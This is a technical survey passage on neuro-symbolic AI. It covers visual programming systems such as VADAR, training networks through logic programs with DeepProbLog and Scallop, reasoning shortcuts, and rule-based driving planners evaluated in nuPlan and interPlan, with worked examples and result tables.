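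Both libraries include a network that will answer any question about an image. If no other function fits, the language model can pass the whole question to that network. This fills the coverage gap but gives up the benefits of a program. In *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that 34% of VisProg's programs for GQA relied on a question about the whole image.

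The hand-written functions also rely on unstated assumptions. ViperGPT's `distance` function counts the pixels between two parts of an image, so it may return a small distance between a lamp post beside the camera and a mountain on the horizon. Marsili and colleagues point out that VisProg's function for finding what is behind an object crops the area *above* it. This works for cups on a table seen from a standing position, because the farther cups appear higher in the picture, but it fails for a lamp hanging over the table. ViperGPT's language model receives only each function's name, inputs and description, plus some examples of use, and not its code, so it may have no way to detect that a function is wrong for the question.

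### VADAR

Marsili and colleagues built VADAR to remove the fixed list. People still supply five starting functions, which locate an object, measure its size in the picture, estimate its distance from the camera, answer a question about its appearance, and check whether two detections are the same object. From there, language models extend the library as follows:

1. A language model reads 15 questions at a time, without their answers, and proposes functions that could help, such as `is_behind`.
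2. Another writes the Python code for each one.
3. The Python interpreter runs the code on placeholder inputs and sends back any error message for a rewrite. If a function calls another that doesn't exist yet, the system writes that one first. It drops a function after five failures.
4. A language model then writes a program for each question with the enlarged library.

The interpreter catches functions that crash, but a function that runs smoothly and computes the wrong thing will pass.

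To test VADAR, Marsili and colleagues wrote Omni3D-Bench, a set of 500 questions about sizes and positions in photographs. One asks how tall a table would be if the frontmost chair were 6 metres tall. An object's real height is proportional to its height in pixels times its distance from the camera. Suppose the chair is 300 pixels tall at a distance of 2 metres, and the table is 200 pixels tall at 3 metres. Then

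$$\text{table height} = 6 \times \frac{200 \times 3}{300 \times 2} = 6 \text{ metres}$$

A program that compared only the pixels would answer 4 metres.

The table below gives the accuracy of the three program-writing systems and of GPT-4o, a 2024 multimodal model that answered directly. For the columns headed "perfect vision", Marsili and colleagues assumed that the vision functions gave correct output, so only faulty programs counted as errors. On Omni3D-Bench, they did this by checking the programs for 50 questions by hand.

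| | CLEVR | CLEVR, perfect vision | Omni3D-Bench | Omni3D-Bench, perfect vision | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | 31.2% | 39.9% | 13.5% | 66.0% | 46.9% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% | 54.9% | 42.0% |
| VADAR | 53.6% | 83.0% | 40.4% | 94.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o, no program | 58.4% | | 42.9% | | 54.9% |

On CLEVR, VADAR lost 17 points to faulty programs and another 29 to vision errors. Marsili and colleagues report on their project page that the most common errors were missed objects and wrong answers from the vision networks, especially when objects were heavily hidden. VADAR also often struggled with questions that take five or more steps.

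VADAR's lead over the older systems doesn't show that its new functions helped, because it also used different vision networks, and ViperGPT ran on an older language model, GPT-3.5, with which it had done better. In a more direct test on 100 CLEVR questions, VADAR got 66.7% right, and a version that wrote programs without first building a library got 60.7%. The supplement to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.9 points between VADAR's runs on CLEVR, so a gap of six points on so few questions is weak evidence. On GQA, where most questions are about appearance and take a single step, VADAR did no better than VisProg.

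VADAR scored 53.6% on a sample of the kind of questions that NS-VQA had answered almost perfectly seven years earlier. NS-VQA had functions written for CLEVR and a vision network trained on CLEVR pictures, while VADAR had no training on CLEVR. However, VADAR can attempt a question about the height of a table, which NS-VQA's functions cannot express.

### Newer systems and models without programs

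Later work has changed how systems get and use their functions. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) criticises VADAR for guessing which functions will be useful before it has solved any problems. Its proposed system first solves problems with basic tools, then turns recurring patterns in the solutions into new functions. *pySpatial* (2026) returns to a fixed list, but one designed for three dimensions, with functions that reconstruct a scene, turn the camera and produce a view from a new position. *Task-Adaptive Grounded 3D-Programmers Using 2D VLMs* (2026) notes that VisProg, ViperGPT and VADAR, which all work from flat images, cannot directly take in 3D data such as a scan of a room.

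*SpatialClaw* (2026), from NVIDIA, addresses a different weakness. VADAR writes its whole program from the question alone, before using the picture. In *SpatialClaw*, the model writes a few lines of code, looks at the result, and decides what to do next. People still choose the basic vision and geometry functions.

The technology site gmagazine published average scores for these systems on 20 tests of spatial reasoning, all using the 2026 multimodal model Gemma 4 31B. The model scored 53.4 without tools. VADAR scored 40.5 and pySpatial 47.8, both below the model alone, although an asterisk beside VADAR's score suggests that it may not be fully comparable. SpatialClaw scored 59.9. When the model had SpatialClaw's functions but had to write the entire program in advance, it scored 55.2, which is 1.8 points more than without tools. Most of SpatialClaw's gain therefore came from letting the model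 see intermediate results, such as a missed object, while it could still change the program.

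## Training a neural network through a fixed program

NS-CL learned to recognise red objects without colour labels because its training worked backwards from the final answer through the hand-written functions. The programming languages DeepProbLog and Scallop offer the same method for a wide range of rules. The programmer supplies the rule and a set of inputs with their correct answers, and training adjusts the network until the network and rule together produce those answers. Nobody has to label the symbols the network passes to the rule, which saves a great deal of work but leaves those symbols unchecked.

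### Learning digits from their sums

The standard example, from *DeepProbLog* (2018), is the addition of two handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two pictures and their sum, such as pictures of a 3 and a 5 with the number 8. For each picture, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that give the correct sum:

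$$P(8) = \sum_{i=0}^{8} p_1(i)\,p_2(8-i)$$

Here $p_1(i)$ is the probability that the first picture shows the digit $i$, and $p_2$ is the same for the second picture. Training changes the network so that $\log P(8)$ rises. The derivative gives the effect on each digit:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(8)}{\partial p_1(i)} = \frac{p_2(8-i)}{P(8)}$$

Suppose the network gives the first picture 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "8", and the second 0.7 for "5" and 0.3 for "6". Of the possible pairs, only 3 + 5 makes 8, so $P(8)$ is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The derivative of $\log P(8)$ with respect to the first picture's probability of "3" is 0.7/0.42, or about 1.7. For "8" it is zero, because the second picture would have to be a 0, and the network gives that no probability. Training therefore pushes the first picture towards "3", although the picture is not labelled as a 3.

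At the start of training, the network assigns about equal probability to every digit, and nine different pairs make 8. Some other sums are more informative. Only two zeros make 0, and once the network can recognise zeros, a sum of 1 with a zero in the pair means the other digit is a 1.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) reports that DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than a plain network trained to output the sum of two digits directly. The plain network had to learn 100 pairs of digits, while DeepProbLog's network had to learn only the ten digits.

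### Longer sums

For numbers with several digits, DeepProbLog applies the same digit network to each picture, and the program multiplies by powers of ten. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Two four-digit numbers contain eight digits, which gives $10^8$ possible readings. *DeepProofLog* (2025), which describes a later system, adds column by column, as children do at school:

$$s = a + b + \text{carry}, \qquad \text{digit} = s \bmod 10, \qquad \text{new carry} = \lfloor s/10 \rfloor$$

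Each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so four columns need 800 instead of 100 million.

Many rules are harder to split up. Marra and colleagues point out that the exact calculation belongs to a class of counting problems called #P-hard, for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. *Scallop* (2023) offers approximations. Programmers write its rules in an extension of Datalog, a language for querying databases, and the system records which facts each conclusion came from. It can keep only the $k$ most probable derivations. For example, five digits can add up to 20 in 5,631 ways, and with $k = 3$ the calculation uses only three of them. Early in training, when the network's predictions are still unreliable, the correct reading of the digits may not be among those three.

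The rules of addition are the same for numbers of any length, so a network that learns to read digits from short sums should also work on long ones. Marra and colleagues report that networks trained jointly with a symbolic program generalised from shorter to longer digit sequences, and did so better than purely neural systems. The same was true of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, when the number of disks grew. They give no figures, but accuracy on long sums can be roughly estimated from tests by Stein and colleagues, in which Scallop got 97.5% of sums of five single digits right. Adding two fifteen-digit numbers involves 30 digits, six times as many. Since only misread digits would cause errors, accuracy should be about $0.975^6$, or 86%, if reading errors are independent and rarely cancel out.

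### Right answers from wrong symbols

Addition is also special in that only the correct reading of the digits gets every sum right. Suppose the network consistently reads the digit $i$ as some digit $\alpha(i)$. To get every sum right, it needs $\alpha(i) + \alpha(j) = i + j$ for every pair. For two pictures of the same digit, this becomes $2\alpha(i) = 2i$, so $\alpha(i) = i$.

XOR lacks this property. In $y = \text{XOR}(c_1, c_2)$, each symbol is a handwritten 0 or 1 and one network reads both, so there are four possible groundings. For each grounding, the table shows how many of the four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) give the right output under XOR, and how many do if a programmer later reuses the network with AND, which is 1 only for 11.

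| Network reads 0 as | Network reads 1 as | Correct under XOR | Correct under AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

XOR depends only on whether the two digits differ, so a network that swaps 0 and 1 still fits all the data, and a larger training set of the same kind won't rule out the swap. If the program is changed to AND, the network reads 00 as 11 and the program returns 1, while 11 is read as 00 and the program returns 0. Both answers are wrong, although XOR and AND are both correct rules.

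The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" has the same weakness. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light still produces the correct decision, because either symbol leads to "stop". Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing this network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. When someone steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the program returns "go". The ordinary car had the same grounding error, but no test of its driving decisions could have revealed it. The error would have shown only in the car's explanations, which would mention red lights on streets that had none.

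The number of such shortcuts grows very quickly. Suppose the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Three yes-or-no symbols have eight combinations, of which one means "go" and seven mean "stop". A network that takes the whole picture as input could map each of the seven to any of the seven without changing any decision. That gives $7^7 = 823{,}543$ groundings that fit the data, only one of which is correct.

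Even addition has shortcuts if the training data contain too few pairs. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, the data consist of just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, prevent this. The network can get 5 + 5 = 10 right only by reading 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the remaining three digits.

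### When answers determine symbols

These cases have a common form. Let $s$ be a combination of true symbols, $f$ the program, and $\alpha$ the grounding that the network has learned. The grounding fits the data if

$$f(\alpha(s)) = f(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in the training data}$$

Every fitting $\alpha$ other than the correct one is a reasoning shortcut. If there are no shortcuts, a network that fits the answers perfectly must predict the right symbols. This theorem assumes that each input has one correct set of symbols and that each set of symbols has one correct answer. It also assumes that a system can't be certain of an answer while splitting its probability between symbols that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets the last condition, since a network that is uncertain whether a digit is "1" or "2" is also uncertain about the sum.

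The simplest way for a rule to meet the theorem's condition is to give a different answer for every combination of symbols. With two yes-or-no symbols, $y = 2c_1 + c_2$ does this, while "$c_1$ or $c_2$" gives the same answer for three of the four combinations. Useful rules rarely distinguish every combination, because they are usually meant to reduce a complicated situation to a simple decision.

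If one network reads each symbol separately, a weaker condition is enough. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 that the rule only has to give different answers for different repeated symbols, such as 3 and 3 as opposed to 4 and 4. This is the argument about addition in general form. They also showed how errors in the answers limit errors in the symbols when there are $k$ symbols:

$$\text{symbol error} \leq \text{constant} \times (\text{answer error})^{1/k}$$

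The root appears because a misreading is certain to be exposed only when an input contains $k$ copies of the same symbol, all misread in the same way. If the network misreads a small share $\varepsilon$ of the symbols, such inputs make up only about $\varepsilon^k$ of the data. With 1% wrong answers and a constant of 1, the bound allows up to 10% of symbols to be misread for $k = 2$ and 40% for $k = 5$. Real networks can do much better than this worst case. For example, Scallop's 97.5% accuracy on sums of five digits implies that it read about 99.5% of the digits correctly.

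A developer can look for shortcuts before training. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) present countrss, a program that counts the groundings that fit a rule and dataset. With every possible input in the data, it found 6 for the AND of three digits and 24 for the XOR of three. The 6 are the different orders of the digits, including the correct one, since AND gives the same answer in any order. XOR also gives the same answer if the network flips any two digits, which makes four times as many groundings. With only one training example, the count for XOR rose to 192.

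### Remedies and their costs

Marconato and colleagues compare ten ways of preventing shortcuts. These are the main ones:

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols | The network learns directly what a pedestrian looks like | Expensive, and in the worst case people must label every combination of symbols |
| Label a few prototypes | The network compares each new picture with a few labelled examples | All examples of a symbol must look similar to the network |
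| Add constraints to the rule | Some wrong groundings now contradict the rule | Needs expertise, and a rule such as addition leaves nothing to add |
| Train on several tasks at once | A wrong grounding must fit all of them | Needs answers for every task, and the right choice of tasks |
| Reconstruct the picture from the symbols | The network can't merge two symbols that look different | Doesn't prevent swaps, and is very hard for street scenes |
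| Process each object separately | The network can't attribute one object's symbols to another | Something must first locate the objects |

In the driving example, a useful constraint is that a red light and a green light never appear together. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light in a picture that also shows a green light, it breaks this constraint. The constraint only helps if the training data contain such pictures.

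Adding a task can still leave a shortcut. If a network is trained on the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 and must also identify the larger digit in each pair, it could still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. If it must give the product instead, it could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because sums and products are the same in either order. Marconato and colleagues, who propose the product task, say that only the correct reading fits, but it takes all three tasks together to determine the four digits.

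If shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which symbols may be wrong. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and favours different groundings that all fit the answers. One network might label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Where their labels differ, the networks' average is uncertain, and a person can label those symbols first. The method doesn't remove any shortcuts, and it multiplies the compute needed for training.

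These remedies have worked much better on simple pictures than on images of real roads. BDD-OIA contains about 23,000 dashcam images, each labelled for 21 symbols, such as red lights and obstacles, and for four actions (go forward, stop, turn left and turn right). In the results that Marconato and colleagues collected, labelled symbols and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts in tests with handwritten digits and computer-generated shapes. On BDD-OIA, neither prevented all of them, nor did the two less demanding methods that researchers tried there. The other six methods had no results on BDD-OIA.

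### How often it happens

The theory shows that shortcuts can exist, but not that training will find them. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether it does with a set of tasks called rsbench. One task is digit addition, where the two digits in each training example are either both even or both odd. Another is a computer-generated version of BDD-OIA, which let them change the rule after training so that a vehicle may cross a red light in an emergency.

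The comparison covered five systems. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both used the hand-written rule. Logic Tensor Networks replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The other three systems had no rule: a network with labels for some of its symbols, a plain network, and a network that used features from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall if a system misses cases or reports false ones.

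| | Addition: answers | Addition: symbols | Driving: answers | Driving: symbols | Driving: answers under emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Some labelled symbols | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP features | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

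On the addition task, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but nearly all the digits wrong, and it used only about half of the ten digits. The result shows that ordinary training readily leads to shortcuts, but not how common they are in other tasks, because this task was designed to have them.

The driving results are harder to interpret. DeepProbLog lost 18 points under the emergency rule, as one would expect if it had confused its symbols. But the plain network lost 46, so the explicit rule seems to have helped. The network with CLIP features had no hand-written rule, yet it lost only 9 points and scored highest. Good general-purpose vision may have mattered more here than the program.

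### Trained networks and prompted models

One way to use a large general-purpose model's vision is to keep the program but stop training through it. Stein and colleagues compared trained and prompted systems on five tasks. In the trained systems, a small network learned its symbols through the program, using Scallop or a similar method, ISED. In the prompted systems, a large general-purpose model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o received instructions and a few examples, named the symbols, and passed them to a program.

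| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted system |
|---|---|---|
| Sum5: add five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| HWF5: evaluate a handwritten formula | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| CLUTRR: work out how two people in a story are related | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Leaf: identify a plant from a picture of a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |
| CLEVR: answer questions about computer-generated scenes | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Larger models generally did better. As Qwen2.5-VL grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, its score rose from 7.5% to 79.0% on Sum5 but only from 21.5% to 39.0% on Leaf.

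Stein and colleagues argue that part of the trained systems' lead comes from memorising peculiarities of the data. In one Sum5 example, the last digit looks like a 1 but its official label is 2. Gemini classified it as 1 and got the sum wrong, while Scallop's network classified it as 2. The 3% noise test supports this explanation, since it reduced the trained systems' accuracy on HWF5 and Leaf more than the prompted systems'. Even so, the trained systems' leads on these two tasks were so large that they would still have been ahead. On Sum5, noise pushed the trained system below the prompted one.

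Stein and colleagues also checked whether Scallop's correct answers rested on true symbols, looking only at questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted Gemini answered incorrectly. Scallop's network had produced the true symbols for 0% of these questions on CLUTRR, 16% on Leaf and 14% on CLEVR. Scallop's advantage on these questions therefore seldom came from reading the input more accurately. The figures don't cover all of Scallop's correct answers, because they exclude questions that both systems got right.

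### An incomplete program and an unsuitable one

On CLUTRR, the kinship program did not cover every case, so even correct family facts sometimes led to no answer. In one such case, Scallop's network produced the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led the program to the right answer.

Training on final answers can encourage a network to report false facts. Suppose a story says that Anna is Tom's wife and Ben is Anna's brother. Ben is therefore Tom's brother-in-law, but the program has no rule for a wife's brother. It does have a rule for a sister's husband, so it returns "brother-in-law" if the network reports that Anna is Tom's sister and Ben is her husband. Training then rewards the network for reporting these two false facts and penalises it for reporting the true ones.

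Here only the wrong symbols fit the data, whereas in the XOR case the rule was correct and the right symbols fit too. This also makes the coverage gap harder to find. When the prompted system has the correct facts but no answer, a programmer can see that a rule is missing. The trained network obscures the gap because it outputs false facts that work around the missing rule.

The Leaf program is a decision tree taken from a plant identification database. It identifies a species through a fixed series of questions about the leaf's edge, shape and texture. The tree depends on the unstated assumption that these features are visible in the picture, which is often false. One folded leaf looked oblong, and Gemini labelled it oblong. Scallop's network labelled it elliptical, which is correct for the species but not for the leaf as it appeared. The network had apparently learned to recognise the species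 and output whatever features would lead the tree to it.

To check this, Stein and colleagues asked ten people about cases where the two systems disagreed, with 15 questions on each feature. They disagreed with Scallop 58.8% of the time for edges, 60.0% for shapes and 46.7% for texture. But on texture, people agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so it probably can't be judged reliably from these pictures. This also helps explain why larger models improved so little on Leaf.

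If a user only wants the plant's name, Scallop's 81% is more useful than Gemini's 41%. The false symbols become a problem when someone reads them as an explanation, or adds a new species to the tree and expects the network to describe that species' leaves correctly.

### Reading symbols and combining them

A system that identifies symbols correctly may still be unable to use them in new ways. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this with pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. They compared two versions of Logic Tensor Networks, both of which read the digits in their training puzzles with about 95% accuracy. The "grounding-only" version learned to output the whole solution in one step. The other version, iLTN, learned to improve its solution over several steps, checking it against the logical rules each time. They tested both on kinds of puzzles that were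 not in the training data.

| New element in the test puzzles | One-step version | iLTN |
|---|---|---|
| Clues with the digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

The one-step version could read digits but rarely solved the new puzzles, so good grounding alone was not enough to solve them. Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective. With 50 puzzles per test, the differences are too large to be due to chance. However, the name "grounding-only" is slightly misleading, since that version also trained on complete solutions. The experiment compares one step with many steps at least as much as it compares grounding with reasoning.

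Shahid and Rothe also trained iLTN on correct symbols instead of pictures. This version solved on average about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the version that read the digits from pictures. They suggest that training with uncertain symbols makes the reasoning more robust, although they did not test this explanation separately.

The result doesn't carry over directly to DeepProbLog or Scallop, whose programs already contain the reasoning. In the arithmetic test, iLTN received the new rules in logical form and still failed on 48% of the puzzles, because it only approximates logic through repeated small adjustments. An exact solver given the same rules and correctly read digits would have solved them all, but someone would still have had to write the rules.

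## Rule-based driving: benchmark planners and the Cruise accident

Nobody can write down the rules of driving as completely as the rules of Sudoku, but a typical self-driving car has the same two parts as the systems above. Neural networks turn the output of cameras and other sensors into symbols, such as the position and speed of each vehicle, and a program called the planner uses those symbols to choose a path. Some planners follow hand-written rules, while others are neural networks trained on recordings of human drivers. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that a simple rule from 2000 drove better in simulation than every learned planner they tried. They were testing the assumption, behind much of the research on learned planners, that hand-written rules generalise poorly.

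### The Intelligent Driver Model

That rule was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which the traffic researchers Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing devised to simulate congestion. It keeps a car in its lane at a sensible distance from the vehicle ahead by setting the car's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $a$ the maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ determines how sharply the car's acceleration falls as it nears its target speed. In the full model, $s^*$ grows with the car's speed and with how fast the gap is closing.

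Suppose $a$ is 1 m/s², the target speed is 15 m/s, $\delta$ is 4 and the desired gap is 20 metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a 40-metre gap ahead accelerates at 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 m/s². With a 20-metre gap it slows at 0.20 m/s², and with a 10-metre gap it brakes at 3.2 m/s². A person chooses these settings by judgement, whereas engineers have derived some following distances by mathematical proof.

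The only other vehicle in the IDM formula is the one directly ahead, and the model assumes that this vehicle will eventually move. If the vehicle ahead is a parked van, the car slows down smoothly, stops at a safe distance and waits indefinitely.

### Testing planners in nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues ran their tests in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test scene lasts 15 seconds. The simulator gives the planner a detailed map and the true position of every object, so it tests $f$ in $y = f(g(x))$ with a perfect $g$. A planner therefore can't fail because a network has labelled a pedestrian as a red light.

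The score for a scene runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, compliance with the speed limit and time to collision. Serious failures, such as causing a crash or leaving the road, usually reduce the score to zero. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car.

| Planner | Other cars replay recordings | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 53 | 50 |
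| GC-PGP (learned) | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 92 |

The learned planners were much better at a different task, predicting where the human driver in the recording would go over the next eight seconds. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network, PDM-Open, that scored 86 on prediction, compared with 38 for IDM. But it scored only 50 to 54 when it controlled the car. Its small errors took the car slightly off the human's path, and its next prediction started from there. In one example, the car eventually left the road. The planner itself produces this distribution shift, because the recordings come from people who had not made those errors.

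### PDM-Closed

PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built by extending IDM, compares several possible paths before it moves:

1. A search through the map finds the lanes that lead along the route and extracts their centre line.
2. The planner forecasts the traffic by assuming that every vehicle and pedestrian will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It runs IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and along three lines: the centre of the lane, one metre to the left and one metre to the right. This gives 15 candidate paths, each four seconds long.
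4. It simulates how the car would actually move along each path, including the small errors of its steering.
5. A hand-written function scores each result for safety, obedience to traffic rules, progress and comfort.
6. The car follows the path with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

Each part contributes to the score, which fell from 92 to 89 without the side offsets, 88 with a single target speed, and 86 without the traffic forecast.

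The planner's scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, so some of the 15-point gain over IDM may come from building the benchmark's scoring rules into the planner. Johnson and colleagues had warned of the same problem with systems built with explicit knowledge of CLEVR.

A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. A third of the score depended on predicting the human driver's path, which PDM-Closed does poorly, so the team added a neural network to adjust the plan. The network changed only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never used for steering, so the hand-written rules alone controlled the driving.

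### Eighty rare scenes

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes because its candidate paths lie at most one metre from the centre of its lane, while the next lane is usually more than three metres away. The scoring function can only choose among these candidates, even when a path outside them would be better. The nuPlan benchmark hardly exposed this coverage gap.

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for difficult cases in nuPlan's standard test scenes and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of these, a simulator error caused the low score, such as starting the car off the road or making another vehicle run a red light. In another 13, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten involved collisions with pedestrians or merging cars, and none required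 the planner to negotiate a lane change.

They therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 scenes made by adding obstacles, people or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. Fifty of the scenes cover five situations, with ten scenes for each: a construction zone, an accident site, pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, a parked vehicle that leaves room to pass, and a parked vehicle that the car can pass only by using the oncoming lane. The other 30 require lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic. The last two columns of the table cover only these 30.

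| Planner | Standard nuPlan scenes | interPlan | Reached goal lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 30% | 47% |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 10 | 17% | 67% |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 30% | 87% |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 40% | 43% |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 33% | 93% |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM + MOBIL (rules) | 75 | 31 | 52% | 80% |
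| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 0% | 100% |

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42 and it never reached the goal lane, but it still had the highest score. The learned planners, trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenes, did worse than the rules on scenes unlike their training data. Two of the worst, Urban Driver and GC-PGP, output a path directly. DTPP, which uses a learned score to choose among ready-made paths, was one of the two best learned planners.

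The drop of 50 points partly reflects stricter scoring. interPlan also measures how many of the required lane changes a planner completes, and it gives zero to a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle. A car that stops safely behind a crash and stays there therefore scores the same as one that causes another crash. The stopped car isn't much use as a taxi, but it is safer for its passengers.

PDM-Closed's results also vary greatly by scene. It scored 74 where moving over by a metre was enough to pass a parked car, 9 where it had to use the oncoming lane and 0 at accident sites. In scenes with pedestrians, it scored 48, below plain IDM's 66. PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead for some of its decisions, so in two scenes it reacted too late to avoid hitting someone. In another, it swerved past the pedestrians at speed when it should have waited.

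MOBIL is a hand-written rule for deciding when to change lanes. Adding it to IDM closed part of the coverage gap, and the car reached the goal lane in 52% of the lane-change scenes. But it also collided in 20% of them, and the overall score stayed at 31. Some collisions happened because MOBIL relies on an unstated condition, that cars approaching from behind will brake. Hallgarten and colleagues had included assertive drivers who did not react until the car had fully entered their lane.

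They also had a language model choose one of five hand-written behaviours, such as "merge left" or "stop and wait", and PDM-Closed then worked out the path. This combination scored 53 with a small Llama model, 48 with a larger Llama model and 40 with GPT-3.5. The language models scored between 16 and 22 when they had to produce the path themselves. They are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

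### Traffic that follows the same rule

In nuPlan's reactive scenes, the other cars also follow IDM. They stay in the centre of their lanes and react only to what is directly ahead, whereas real drivers swerve, cut in and make room for one another. A planner may therefore rely on orderly traffic even though its programmers never wrote that condition into it.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested planners in more realistic traffic. It used a neural network instead of IDM to control the cars most likely to interact with the planner's car, while the other cars replayed their recorded movements. The network's traffic resembled real traffic much more closely than IDM's did, both in the variety of paths and in how near cars came to colliding. The table gives the planners' scores on a random set of nuPlan scenes and on a hard set.

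| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

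PDM-Closed lost only one point on the random scenes, so the unstated condition rarely matters in ordinary driving. On the hard scenes it lost eight points, and two learned planners overtook it. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic. They did not isolate the mechanism, but a likely cause is PDM-Closed's forecast, which assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. This assumption works well for cars that hold their lanes but badly for a car about to cut in.

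The last row of the table shows how artificial IDM traffic is. An exact copy of the human driver's recorded drive scored only 75.9 on the random scenes because the IDM cars did not behave as the real ones had.

It also suggests caution about the learned planners' gains, because traffic in nuPlan-R stays closer to the recordings, which favours any planner that imitates the recorded driver. Four of the five learned planners in the study improved, but some of that improvement may come from this advantage. The fall in the rule-based scores is better evidence, since PDM-Closed does not imitate a driver.

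### Repairing the rules by hand

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, took PDM-Closed and repaired its known weaknesses. Their planner, RAD, differs from it in five ways:

- PDM-Closed chooses its lanes once, at the start of a scene, and its code contains a to-do note about finding more occasions to replan. RAD searches the map again at every step.
- It adds candidate paths along neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic.
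- Its score rewards paths that end closer to the destination.
- It adds ready-made manoeuvres, such as swerves, that an algorithm extracted from recordings of human driving. RAD is therefore not entirely hand-written.
- When something blocks the way, it reduces the penalties for leaving the permitted driving area or driving in the wrong direction.

RAD scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues also built LAD, a learned planner based on a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 40. A hybrid that adds LAD's proposed path to the candidates and uses hand-written rules to choose among them scored 74. This two-point gain is little evidence that adding LAD improved on RAD, because with 80 scenes, just two going from complete failure to a perfect score would raise the result by more than that.

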